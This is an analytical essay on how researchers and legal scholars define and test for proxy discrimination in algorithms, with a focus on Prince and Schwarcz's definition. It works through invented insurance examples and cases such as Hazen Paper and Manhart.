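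The other test used 125 applications for consumer credit in Japan. The data came with an expert's rules, one of which rejected unemployed, unmarried women. Datta and colleagues removed gender and trained a decision tree, whose first split was on whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness had an association of 0.020 with gender, compared with 0.005 for the tree as a whole. In a table as symmetrical as the one for the 200 policyholders, a score of 0.020 would mean guessing the protected attribute correctly for about 62% of people. Datta and colleagues suggest that a lender could justify asking about joblessness as a business necessity.

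### Letting the other features respond

Influence holds every other input fixed. In life, a change in one feature often changes others. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, take this into account with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A proxy in their sense is a variable that lies downstream of the protected attribute and that somebody has decided should not affect the prediction. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if

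Pr[Ŷ | do(P=p)] = Pr[Ŷ | do(P=p′)]

for all values p and p′. Here do(P=p) sets the feature to p and lets everything that depends on it adjust. The resulting change in the prediction is the feature's total effect.

Suppose living in a district with poor public transport causes people to drive 2,000 more miles a year. An insurer charges £50 per thousand miles but deducts £100 for anyone who lives there. Two people who both drive 10,000 miles pay £500 outside the district and £400 inside it, so the address has influence. But a person who moved into the district would go from 10,000 to 12,000 miles and still pay £500. The total effect of the address on the price is zero, so Kilbertus and colleagues would find no proxy discrimination, but Datta and colleagues would find proxy use if the address is strongly enough correlated with race.

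This is a version of Kilbertus and colleagues' example, in which the predictor is λ(X − βP). X is a feature that the proxy P affects, β is the size of that effect and λ is any weight. They want the predictor to have access to P so that it can cancel P's effect on X. A model that ignored the address and charged by the mile would fail their test, because moving into the district would raise the price by £100, even though the address would have no influence on the model. Leaving the proxy out is enough to pass only when it does not affect any of the other features.

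For a law that forbids insurers to use an address, influence is the natural test. If the aim is that nobody should pay more because of where they live, total effect is a better test, but it is much harder to measure. The difference in average mileage between the district and elsewhere may not equal the effect of living there, because membership of the protected group could affect both address and mileage. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the causal graph is correct, and they ran no experiments.

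Tschantz also questions whether a proxy has to be an effect of the protected attribute. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both the willingness and low healthcare costs, and neither causes the other, but the question would still serve the employer's purpose.

### Linear regression and policing

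Reading a program expression by expression works for a decision tree but not for a long sum. A linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, and any group of terms could be a proxy. With 90 inputs there are about 10²⁷ groups. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, made the problem harder and then solved it. They allow a component of the model to include any fraction of each term:

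C = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

Fractions matter because all of one term plus half of another may correlate more strongly with race than either term alone or the full sum of both. Association is now the squared correlation between C and T, and influence is the variance of C divided by the variance of the prediction. A price based only on the district address would have an association of 0.36 (0.6 squared) and an influence of 1.

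Because the fractions vary continuously, Yeom and colleagues can treat the search for the most influential component with at least a given association as a geometry problem. Standard software can solve an approximate version quickly, and both the exact and approximate versions ran in under a second. The approximation overstates influence, so it can produce false positives, but if it finds no proxy above the thresholds, the model contains none.

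They also let an auditor exempt one input whose use is justified. A proxy is exempt if it is no longer a proxy when that input is left out and it is not much more strongly associated with T than the input is by itself. The second condition is meant to stop a firm from combining a permitted input with others to make a better proxy.

They first applied the method to Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They did not have the model, so they fitted a linear one to the scores of 290,085 people, which explained about 80% of the variation. The strongest proxies for race were these:

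| Minimum association with race | Greatest influence found |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 |

Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. The model passes when both are 0.05, but it fails when the minimum association is 0.03, which is a correlation of about 0.17. Exempting gang membership left no component with an association of 0.033 or more, so much of the proxy use came from that one input. These results are reassuring about their linear copy, but the fifth of the variation that the copy missed could contain other proxies.

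They deliberately built the second model to be bad. It used 90 social and economic variables to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities, with the gap between the Black and white shares of the population as the protected attribute. The crime rate had an association of 0.48 with this gap, and the model's predictions had an association of 0.65. One component made from 58 of the inputs reached 0.85, but no single input exceeded 0.73, so an audit of the inputs one by one would have missed the strongest proxy.

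Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions. This is possible because the rest of the model cancelled most of it. It is hard to say that a component drives the decisions when it mostly cancels out, so there is some appeal in looking at what is left after cancellation, as Kilbertus and colleagues prefer.

### Single decisions and missing thresholds

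A rejected applicant may care more about that one decision than about the whole model. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define an explanation of a decision as a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. The set must be minimal, so that dropping any fact would lose the guarantee. They call an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination if it does not mention the protected attribute but every real person it fits has the same value of that attribute. They count a decision as biased if every explanation of it either is such a factor or mentions the protected attribute.

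Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a model trained on German credit data rates as a good risk. The explanation for his rating includes that he is single and wants the loan for a car. No woman in the data fits that description, so the explanation applies only to men, and Sonna and Grastien conclude that he got his rating primarily because of his gender. But many single women buy cars, and their absence from one data set does not show that the model's rating depended on his gender.

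Other recent proposals drop influence or replace the thresholds. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, tests features by how much they reveal about group membership, whether or not a model uses them. The test finds the value or range of a feature at which a group is most concentrated, and measures how much it multiplies the odds of membership. Living in the district raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4. A fixed factor treats small groups more evenly than a fixed percentage would. A factor of 19 corresponds to a concentration of 95% if the group is half the population, but only 37% if it is 3%. Sharma uses the most revealing value or range instead of an average because one such value can be enough for a complex model to treat some people differently. A flagged feature can stay in the model once a correction computed from the other features has made it less revealing.

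How high to set such thresholds is a matter of choice. Fagan would postpone that choice by comparing the available decision tools and preferring the one with the least total proxy power. Lawmakers could set caps later, once courts and developers had more experience.

### When both conditions hold by coincidence

The main weakness of the test is that it checks correlation and influence separately, and better thresholds would not fix this. A feature can be correlated with the protected attribute and change the decision even when the correlation has nothing to do with the influence. The genetic test for sickle cell anaemia meets both conditions once the thresholds are low enough, although the clinic uses it because the gene causes the disease.

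Tschantz's gym is a harder case because the correlation is perfect. Suppose that half the members are women and that a model uses a member's locker room to predict which of two exits they want to be picked up at. The locker room has an association of 1 with sex and an influence of 0.5. The bank that refuses everyone from the Black zip codes gets the same two figures for race. The human judge has to tell these cases apart, and would do so by asking why each model uses its input. The gym's model uses the locker room because of where the exits are, while the bank's model uses the zip code because of who lives there.

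## Prince and Schwarcz's definition: a feature that is useful because of the correlation

Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact, so a neutral practice qualifies only if it disproportionately harms members of a protected group. The practice must also be useful to the discriminator, and its usefulness must derive, "at least in part, from the very fact that it produces a disparate impact".

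This wording is puzzling at first, because an insurer that wants to predict claims gains nothing from harming anyone. It gains from sorting people by the protected attribute, and the harm follows from the sorting. Prince and Schwarcz are clearer a few pages later, where they reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases in which a variable helps an algorithm predict because it is correlated with membership of the protected group. If a variable predicts the outcome for some other reason, they call its correlation with membership fortuitous. They think most legal writing on algorithms confuses the two situations. One of their examples is Kim's description of proxies, which requires only that a variable be correlated with both the protected group and the outcome.

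### The same prices for different reasons

The example of the 200 policyholders shows why this definition requires more than correlation and influence. Suppose two insurers each have a portfolio in which 80 of the 100 members of the protected group and 20 of the 100 others live in the district. Neither insurer records who belongs to the protected group. In the first portfolio, a person's claims depend only on the group, and in the second they depend only on the address.

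| Average yearly claims | First portfolio | Second portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group, in the district | £600 | £560 |
| Protected group, elsewhere | £600 | £440 |
| Others, in the district | £400 | £560 |
| Others, elsewhere | £400 | £440 |
| Everyone in the district | £560 | £560 |
| Everyone elsewhere | £440 | £440 |

If each insurer ignores expenses and profit and charges people the average cost at their kind of address, both will charge £560 in the district and £440 elsewhere. The protected group will pay £536 on average and the others £464. Address has the same correlation with the protected attribute and the same influence on the price in both portfolios, so the correlation-plus-influence test gives the same result for both insurers.

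Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, only the first insurer is engaging in proxy discrimination. It finds the address useful only because the address indicates who is likely to belong to the protected group. Within either group, people in the district cost no more than people elsewhere. The second insurer would find a £120 difference within each group, and the address would be just as useful to it if both groups were equally likely to live in the district.

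The definition also excludes the sickle-cell test and the gym's locker room, since the usefulness of each has nothing to do with its correlation with race or sex. Tschantz calls the definition "second-order" because it concerns how one relationship, the correlation, brings about another, the use.

A real example, though one without a protected attribute, comes from Texas in the early 1990s. An insurer applied to give homeowners a discount for staying with the company and submitted a chart showing that claims fell relative to premiums with each year a customer stayed. But the data combined homeowners' policies with renters' policies, which had consistently higher claims relative to premiums. Renters also tended to leave sooner, so the long-standing customers were mostly homeowners. Years as a customer appeared to predict claims only because they were correlated with owning a home. Birny Birnbaum,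 a consumer advocate who had worked on insurance in Texas at the time, described the case to US state lawmakers at a hearing recorded in NCOIL's *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting* (2020).

### A Facebook group about genetic testing

Prince and Schwarcz illustrate their definition with a life insurer whose pricing algorithm charges more to applicants who belong to a Facebook group that wants to make genetic testing for BRCA variants more available to African Americans. These variants are inherited changes in two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, that greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. An insurer might be able to get this membership data. Prince and Schwarcz cite a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission about a flaw that could let an algorithm collect the names of people in private Facebook groups.

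Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the insurer would almost certainly be using membership as a proxy for genetic risk. Members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers, so the higher price falls disproportionately on people with a genetic predisposition. That connection is presumably also why the algorithm selected the group. If the model controlled for genetic predisposition, membership would probably stop predicting claims.

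Suppose that applicants with a BRCA variant cost the insurer $2,000 a year in expected claims and everyone else costs $500. Suppose also that one in five members of the Facebook group has a variant, compared with one in 500 other applicants. Members then cost $800 on average and non-members $503. But members cost the same as non-members with the same test result, so an insurer that knew everyone's results could not predict claims any better by also knowing who was in the group.

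Whether this is illegal is a separate matter. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) does not cover life insurers, and the rules for them differ from state to state.

The higher price would probably also fall more heavily on Black applicants, since the group is about testing for African Americans. Prince and Schwarcz nevertheless think membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race. Suppose, in the invented figures, that variants are as common among Black members as among other members, and likewise for non-members. Members then cost $297 more than non-members, both among Black applicants and among everyone else.

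The conclusion about race depends on Prince and Schwarcz's stated assumption that variables like income or access to healthcare can explain any difference in life expectancy between African Americans and other applicants. Suppose instead that Black applicants cost $100 more a year for reasons that the model's other variables do not capture, and that 90% of members and 10% of non-members are Black. Membership would then be a proxy for race as well as for genetic risk. The gap between members and non-members would be $377, of which $80 would come from the correlation between membership and race and would disappear once the model controlled for race.

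Even if income and healthcare explain the difference in principle, the insurer's model also has to include them. If the model has no information on income, membership might help predict claims because it indicates race, which in turn indicates income. Prince and Schwarcz count this as indirect proxy discrimination. So membership in the same Facebook group could be a proxy for race at one insurer but not at another that keeps better records.

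### Intentional proxy discrimination and the pension case

In intentional proxy discrimination, such as redlining, the discriminator knows about the correlation and acts because of it. As evidence that insurers cared about race itself, Prince and Schwarcz cite 1950s textbooks that told underwriters it was important to determine an applicant's race and ethnicity.

*Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins*, in which a company fired an employee shortly before his pension vested, shows why the employer's motive matters. Firing people to avoid paying pensions saves money for a reason unrelated to age, and a younger employee who joined early enough could be just as close to qualifying.

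Prince and Schwarcz quote the US Supreme Court on how pension status could stand in for age: "the employer may suppose a correlation between the two factors and act accordingly". Two companies could therefore dismiss the same people under the same rule, one to save on pensions and the other to get rid of older workers. Only the second would be using pension status as a proxy for age, but an auditor with complete staff records might find no difference between the two companies.

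The Court's word "suppose" also covers an employer who is wrong about the correlation. If the employees close to a pension were no older than the rest, firing them would not disproportionately harm older workers. Prince and Schwarcz's definition would not apply then, because it requires a disparate impact. The employer could still be liable for disparate treatment, which depends on its intent.

### Unintentional proxy discrimination

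A firm can also use a proxy without meaning to, when a neutral feature improves its forecasts because it correlates with the protected attribute. Prince and Schwarcz's life insurer has presumably set its algorithm only to minimise future claims. The insurer may not know that the model uses Facebook groups, or it may know this but not realise that the groups reveal genetic risk. Critics make a similar accusation about credit scores in car insurance. Prince and Schwarcz consider the accusation plausible but not supported by the evidence.

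Knowing about a correlation does not by itself make the discrimination intentional. An insurer may know that credit scores are correlated with race and still believe that the scores predict claims because they measure how careful people are. But Prince and Schwarcz leave open the possibility that a firm discriminates intentionally if it knows that its algorithm is discriminating and continues to use it. The life insurer's discrimination might therefore change from unintentional to intentional if it finds out why the Facebook group predicts claims and keeps using the same model.

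The distinction matters because different legal theories apply:

| Situation | Why the feature is useful | Legal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional proxy discrimination, such as redlining | It lets the firm exclude the protected group covertly | Disparate treatment, and often disparate impact too |
| Unintentional proxy discrimination, such as the BRCA group and genetic risk | Its correlation with the protected attribute helps to predict a legitimate outcome | Disparate impact, where the law recognises it |
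| No proxy discrimination, such as the BRCA group and race | It predicts the outcome for a reason unrelated to the protected attribute | Disparate impact, where the law recognises it |

Prince and Schwarcz define all proxy discrimination as a subset of disparate impact but also classify the intentional kind as disparate treatment. These positions are compatible, since a bank that refuses to serve a Black neighbourhood in order to avoid Black customers both intends the exclusion and causes disproportionate harm. Unintentional proxies pose a difficulty where disparate impact claims are unavailable. GINA, for instance, expressly excludes private disparate impact claims. An employer whose algorithm relied on an unintended proxy for genetic risk could therefore meet Prince and Schwarcz's definition without giving rejected applicants a disparate impact claim under the Act.

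### What "at least in part" adds

Most features will be useful for several reasons, because few outcomes have a single cause. Suppose each of the 200 policyholders costs £420 a year, plus £100 if they belong to the protected group and £60 if they live in the district. An insurer that knows only people's addresses would again find average costs of £560 in the district and £440 elsewhere. Half of the £120 difference is the effect of the district itself. The other £60 arises because the protected group's share of the population is 60 percentage points higher in the district (80%, compared with 20% elsewhere), and each member costs £100 more. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the address is a proxy because some of its usefulness comes from its correlation with group membership.

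Without the words "at least in part", a firm could defend almost any proxy by finding some small additional reason for using it. A neighbourhood would not count as a proxy even if £119 of its £120 surcharge were due to race and only £1 to burglary. But the definition sets no minimum for how much the correlation must contribute. If belonging to the protected group added £1 to a person's claims instead of £100, the correlation would contribute 60p to the difference in price, and the address would still satisfy the definition. Kraemer and colleagues' definition has the opposite fault, because it excludes any feature that adds predictive power of its own. A regulator who adopted Prince and Schwarcz's definition would still have to decide how much predictive power from the correlation is too much.

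Mixed motives raise the same question about intentional proxy discrimination. A company might fire people close to their pensions mainly to save money but also because it wants a younger workforce. Pension status would then be useful partly because it correlates with age, which is enough under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. The Court set a higher standard in *Hazen Paper*, holding that a disparate treatment claim fails unless the protected trait had a determinative influence on the employer's decision.

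### Useful to the firm or to the algorithm

Prince and Schwarcz require the practice to be useful "to the discriminator", but do not always mean the same thing by this. In some passages the feature is useful to the firm, and in others it helps the AI predict the outcome it was programmed to predict. A feature that does one usually does the other, because the firm chooses the outcome, the algorithm selects features that predict it, and the firm profits from the better predictions.

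In redlining, address was useful to banks that wanted to avoid Black customers, even where it predicted losses poorly. A standard learning algorithm selects features for accuracy. Tschantz points out that a firm with a discriminatory aim like this would therefore need to write the model by hand or choose an algorithm that uses the feature whether or not it improves the predictions.

A feature can also improve a model's fit without benefiting the firm. Suppose the protected group had higher claims in the insurer's old records because of a hazard that no longer exists. The algorithm would use the address because it improved the fit to those records, and the model would overcharge people in the district. The insurer might lose money as they left for its competitors. If "useful" means profitable for the firm, this would not be proxy discrimination. It seems better to count it, since the model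 uses the address because of its correlation with the protected group, and the customers pay more whether or not the insurer benefits.

A feature is less plausibly useful to the finished model than to the firm or the algorithm. An algorithm has a goal only in the sense that somebody programmed it to reduce errors, and a feature can help it do that. A trained model is a fixed rule. A feature can influence its output, but that is the influence condition and does not explain why the feature is in the model.

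Prince and Schwarcz also consider firms that predict how strongly customers will react to a price change, rather than how risky they are. If members of a protected group were less likely to switch insurers, a feature that identified them could be useful for charging them more, even if their claims were no higher than anyone else's.

### Prince's version for state legislators

In December 2020, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) held the hearing at which Birnbaum spoke. One of the committee's tasks was to define "proxy discrimination", which its chair said had appeared in regulatory documents without being defined. Prince's slides for the legislators, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gave a shorter definition for algorithms. It still requires a disparate impact, but the other condition is now that the "usefulness (predictive power)" of a neutral trait arises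 from the trait's correlation with a legally prohibited characteristic.

This wording removes the awkward suggestion that a firm benefits from the harm itself, and makes clear that, for algorithms, usefulness means predictive power. A redliner who doesn't care about prediction would not fit, although Prince's slides still include redlining as an example of intentional proxy discrimination. The wording also drops "at least in part", so it is unclear whether all of the predictive power has to come from the correlation.

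In Prince's two examples, shopping at a men's clothing store might predict car insurance claims through gender, and Facebook "likes" might predict mortality through race. The second example depends on race helping to predict mortality, which the assumption about income and healthcare ruled out in the case of the BRCA group.

Laura Foggan, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, took a narrower view at the hearing. According to NCOIL's minutes, she said that existing law already barred insurers from using a proxy "for the purpose of discriminating" on a prohibited basis. She also said that state laws treat a rating factor as fair once an insurer has shown that it has predictive value, except where legislatures have banned a factor such as race outright. Her account covers intentional proxies. An unintentional proxy would pass the test of predictive value, because the algorithm uses it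 to predict claims.

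## Why insurance and anti-discrimination scholars ask for the reason behind the use

Foggan's exception for factors that legislatures have banned is central to Prince and Schwarcz's case. State laws generally stop life, car, property and disability insurers from using traits that do not predict risk, so a ban on a specific trait makes a difference only when that trait predicts claims.

Victims of partner abuse are the clearest example. Insurers often discriminated against them because they were in fact at greater risk of death, injury and property damage. Many states outlawed the practice anyway. Several states also bar car insurers from pricing by sex, another trait that predicts claims.

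In the first of the two invented portfolios, members of the protected group cost £600 a year and everyone else costs £400, so an insurer that could price by group would charge members £200 more. Under a ban, and with no other information, it would charge everyone £500. If it knew each customer's address, it would charge members £72 more on average, which restores 36% of the banned price difference. A proxy more closely correlated with the group would restore more.

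### Four aims behind the bans

An insurer can do this without being hostile to anyone, so Prince and Schwarcz have to explain what is wrong with it. They start with ordinary statistical discrimination. If an employer needs tall staff and hires only men, critics can object that he should have measured the applicants' height. That objection fails when the protected attribute is "directly predictive", meaning that available neutral data cannot capture its predictive power more directly. For example, a health insurer forecasting the cost of an inherited disease may have nothing better than a genetic test. The insurer's reasoning and motive are not at fault, so Prince and Schwarcz conclude that a law against using the test must aim to prevent certain outcomes. They find four aims in such laws.

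Some anti-discrimination laws aim to share risk. Early insurers typically charged everyone in a community the same price, until competitors lured away the safer customers with lower prices. In an unregulated health insurance market, people with serious existing illnesses usually cannot get adequate, affordable cover. US law now limits health insurers' use of medical history, age and sex, so that healthy people help to pay for sick people. Prince and Schwarcz see the same purpose in employment laws that make employers bear some of the cost of pregnancy and disability. When an insurer or employer uses a model that finds proxies for illness or pregnancy, the cost falls back on the people the law relieved of it.

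Lawmakers may also want to avoid deterring valuable behaviour. In the 1990s, campaigners pointed to evidence that people were avoiding genetic tests because they feared discrimination. Congress passed GINA in 2008 largely to remove that fear. A central reason for the state bans on using a history of domestic abuse is that victims might otherwise avoid doctors or the police. If models can infer such things from web browsing or phone locations, the fear may return. Prince and Schwarcz admit that they can't predict how people would react. Some people won't know what to avoid, and others may avoid far more than they need to. After life insurers began to use social media, the *Wall Street Journal* recommended that people post pictures of themselves exercising.

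A further aim is to limit the effects of past discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz cite research on "stereotype threat", in which worrying about confirming a prejudice about their group makes students perform worse. Race might then predict college marks, and a college that acted on the prediction would exclude applicants because of the effects of past prejudice. An applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects may also struggle to get credit, then insurance and healthcare, because each firm's model uses data on the earlier setbacks.

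The last aim is to stop firms from treating individuals as group averages. The leading case is *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made female employees pay more than men into its pension scheme for the same monthly benefit, because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on employment discrimination. The average was accurate, but women who would die young still had to pay the higher contribution. Justice Blackmun, in a separate opinion, doubted that individual treatment was realistic when nobody can predict a person's death, and Chief Justice Burger argued in dissent that actuarial data came as close to it as possible.

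Courts and legislatures usually tolerate the use of group averages more in insurance than in employment, because insurers often have no practical way to judge people one by one. One exception is *Hartford v. Insurance Commissioner*, a 1984 Pennsylvania case about a complaint that men paid more for car insurance than women of the same age with the same driving record. The state's insurance commissioner called this unfair discrimination, and the court agreed, partly because being male does not cause accidents.

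### If outcomes matter, why ask for the reason?

Prince and Schwarcz write that the results of proxy discrimination are troubling "irrespective of how or why they come to fruition". This seems inconsistent with their definition, which depends on why a feature is useful. The protected group pays £72 more on average in both invented portfolios, but Prince and Schwarcz would find proxy discrimination only in the first, because claims in the second depend only on the address.

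The contradiction is partly verbal. When they set aside the question of why, they mean the firm's motive, whereas their definition asks why the feature predicts. But they still need to show that the second question matters to somebody who cares about outcomes. Comparing what each insurer would charge with and without the ban helps:

| What the insurer uses | Extra paid by the protected group, first portfolio | Extra paid by the protected group, second portfolio |
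|---|---|---|
| Group and address | £200 | £72 |
| Address only | £72 | £72 |
| Neither | £0 | £0 |

In the second portfolio, a ban on pricing by group changes nothing for an insurer that knows the address, so using the address does not undo the ban. The £72 reflects the cost of insuring people in the district, which the legislature has not asked anyone else to share. In the first portfolio, the £72 is part of the cost that the legislature wanted to spread. So if the aim is to share a particular risk, whether the price defeats the law depends on why the feature predicts cost.

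The reason also matters if the aim is to avoid treating individuals as averages. Both insurers base their prices on averages, but only the first relies on the average of the group that the law protects.

The other two aims support the definition less well. Suppose the district in the second portfolio has more burglaries, and many members of the protected group live there because banks once refused to lend to them elsewhere. The £72 is then an effect of past discrimination, even though the address would predict claims equally well within each group. A legislator who wanted to stop such effects from accumulating would have as much reason to object to the second insurer as to the first, and a rule against disparate impact as such would serve that purpose better. Hellman makes a similar objection with the example of a bank that uses zip codes, which predict repayment through wealth and income.

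Deterrence depends on which behaviour raises the premium. If an insurer inferred a BRCA variant from a customer's shopping, she would pay the same whether or not she took a genetic test, so she would have no reason to avoid the test. If the insurer used visits to a genetic counsellor or membership of a Facebook support group, she would have a reason to avoid those. She would have the same reason to avoid the support group even if membership predicted claims through something unrelated to genes.

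Prince and Schwarcz do not deny that disparate impact is a serious problem in itself, but they treat whether it should be unlawful on its own as a separate question. There is also a practical argument for the narrower rule in insurance. Groups differ in so many ways that almost any rating factor will cost some protected group more, and a ban on all such differences would clash with state laws that let insurers price by risk. A legislature that forbids only proxies in Prince and Schwarcz's sense can keep both the general permission to price by risk and the specific ban.

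### From rational proxies to data mining

Legal scholars were debating proxies long before insurers used machine learning. Alexander and Cole (1997), in *Discrimination by Proxy*, analysed them under three principles of US constitutional law concerning discrimination, disparate impact and intent. The choice of principle matters when a proxy is both covert and rational. For example, a public agency might find men cheaper to train and set a minimum height to hire more of them. A rule against openly sorting applicants by sex would not cover the height requirement, but a rule about intent would. A rule about impact would cover it even if the agency had never thought about sex.

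Hellman (1998), in *Two Types of Discrimination*, used "proxy" in the other direction. In her sense, a law discriminates by proxy when it classifies people by one trait to reach those with a different, correlated trait. Non-proxy discrimination aims at the classified group itself. A bank that openly refused Black applicants because it expected more of them to default would be using race as a proxy for default, while one that refused them because it did not want Black customers would be engaging in non-proxy discrimination. Hellman argued that the two types raise different moral questions, and that the US Supreme Court mishandled non-proxy discrimination by treating every case as proxy discrimination.

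Tschantz observes that reversing the direction leaves the mathematics the same but often flips people's intuitions. An unintentional proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense involves both directions, because the address stands in for the protected group and the protected group stands in for high claims. *Manhart* concerned only the second direction, since the pension scheme used sex openly to predict length of life. A bank that redlined because it wanted fewer Black customers needed only the first.

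The debate changed when employers began to mine large data sets for predictors. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, describes decision criteria that are "genuinely relevant" but also "happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership". Prince and Schwarcz quote this passage and the one from Kim as evidence that other scholars merge proxy discrimination with disparate impact. The criticism is fair as a point about definitions, since Barocas and Selbst's passage describes a fortuitous correlation.

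But a better definition does not remove Barocas and Selbst's worry. In *Discrimination by Database*, a review of their draft, Grimmelmann (2014) described it as a conflict between civil rights law's mission to stop acts of discrimination and its mission to end the subordination of whole groups. Data mining makes the conflict harder to ignore because individual acts of discrimination can no longer be picked out in the data, even though past discrimination has shaped the data throughout. A model could therefore be accurate, contain no proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, and still perpetuate a group's disadvantage.

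Barocas and Selbst doubted that the courts would let employers correct for this. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017) reports their view that any correction would need conscious rebalancing by race, which the US Supreme Court had condemned as disparate treatment in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In that case, New Haven had thrown out the results of its firefighters' exams because of their racial pattern. Barocas and Selbst expected data mining to keep making inequality worse until society was willing to discuss how much disparate impact it would tolerate.

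### How a proxy passes as a business necessity

Prince and Schwarcz are equally pessimistic about disparate impact law, but for a different reason. The law works reasonably well against intentional proxies. A redlining bank will struggle to prove a business necessity, and the plaintiff can show that any reason it gives is a pretext. But an algorithm selects an unintentional proxy because the proxy is predictive. If a firm can prove business necessity by showing that its model is predictive, it will win whenever the model works.

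Kim had noticed the same circularity. Prince and Schwarcz quote her calling it "tautological" to ask whether a model is job-related if that means only that it is statistically correlated with the job. Both of the invented insurers could go to court with the same evidence, that people in the district cost £120 a year more than people elsewhere, and both would succeed. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what people cost within each group, which this version of the defence does not require insurers to show.

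Prince and Schwarcz also see no obvious way for a plaintiff to propose a less discriminatory alternative, since the algorithm is already so good at finding the best predictors. This part of their argument is weaker, because several models may predict about equally well while affecting protected groups differently, and an algorithm optimized only for accuracy won't necessarily select the least harmful one. The greater obstacle may be that the plaintiff has neither the model nor the data needed to search for an alternative.

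### Making the employer explain the model

Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Westreich, an epidemiologist, thought that courts could answer the argument with the law they already had. Prince and Schwarcz call their essay the clearest exception to the confusion between proxies and disparate impact. Grimmelmann and Westreich wrote it as a judgment by the supreme court of Zootopia, a fictional US state whose inhabitants are all animals. Its police department has trained a hiring model on thousands of facts about past and present officers, including their addresses, credit scores and favourite songs. It deleted species from the data first. The model predicts performance on an index that both sides accept, but since adopting it the department has hired almost nobody but carnivores. Four officers represent the data:

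| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The model gives each officer the average for carnivores or herbivores, yet it works by the usual statistical standards. Officers who score 100 perform at 100 on average, those who score 150 perform at 150 on average, and the correlation between score and performance is about 0.45. With a hiring threshold of 120, the model would accept Bert and reject Charles, who is a much better officer. A model based only on home address could produce the same four scores, since Bert and Denise live in different neighbourhoods from the other two.

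The lower courts in the story accept the correlation as proof of business necessity and require the herbivores to suggest something better. Grimmelmann and Westreich's court reverses. Once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer must show that the model's scores explain job performance and do not merely correlate with it. The employer might explain how each of the most heavily weighted factors is connected to the work, for example that officers who run fast catch more suspects. The model also adds 1.8 points for one applicant if his favourite song is "Try Everything". This looks absurd, but the court would accept it if there were good evidence that officers who listen to up-tempo songs exercise more and so become better at chases.

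The burden falls on the employer because it has the data and chose the model. If it keeps the details secret, it cannot rely on the model's accuracy in its defence. It also doesn't matter whether the employer knew that the model was identifying carnivores, because a test that depended on knowledge would encourage employers not to check. The idea had a precedent in US banking. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, advised that a variable in a credit score should have both a statistical relationship to loan performance and "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness".

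This answers the objection about business necessity, at least in clear cases. The second invented insurer could explain its prices by showing that burglaries are more common in the district, while the first could not explain why the district costs more to insure without mentioning who lives there.

Most cases will be less clear. People are good at inventing reasons for a correlation once they have seen it, and a true explanation may cover only part of a feature's predictive power. Running speed could help officers catch suspects and also help a model identify carnivores. Even if the employer convincingly explained how speed helps catch suspects, we would not know how much of the feature's weight came from identifying carnivores. The requirement can also be too strict. A feature may predict for an innocent reason that nobody has yet discovered, and the employer would still have to give it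 up. Grimmelmann and Westreich accept this consequence and would have employers close the gap "either by mining less or by explaining more".

### Who should look for the alternative, and what counts as race

Fagan (2025) would instead leave plaintiffs to produce the less discriminatory alternative, because he thinks they are best placed to keep defendants honest, provided they can get the data needed to test it. His proposal deals with the obstacle that Prince and Schwarcz saw for plaintiffs, but only if firms must hand over the data. Under Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule, the employer loses if nobody can explain the model, whereas Fagan's would let a plaintiff win without any explanation by producing a model that does the job with less harm. Prince and Schwarcz's reforms include both disclosure and a requirement for plausible causal connections, so they combine elements of both approaches.

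*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises a more basic doubt about whether race can be separated from its proxies at all. The article begins with Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant and US Army veteran who applied for citizenship when the law limited naturalisation to white people and people of African origin or descent. An appeals court asked the US Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was not. The judges decided his race from his caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace. If features like these help to make up what people mean by race, it is paradoxical to ask what they would predict with race held fixed. On this view, deciding which features are racial proxies is a political choice, and programmers now make it with little supervision.

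The objection has less force against a definition of proxies for genetic risk. A BRCA variant is in a person's DNA regardless of which Facebook groups she joins, so it makes sense to ask whether group membership predicts claims among people with the same test result. An analyst can do the same calculation for race using the categories people chose on a form, but a feature could look like a proxy under one form's categories and not under another's.

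## What it means for a correlation to induce a use

Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on the word "because". In a clear example, most people can see what it means for a feature to be useful because of a correlation, but an auditor needs something to calculate. Tschantz tried to supply it by breaking the published definitions into parts and describing those parts in terms of statistics, causes and intentions.

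### Relations between relations

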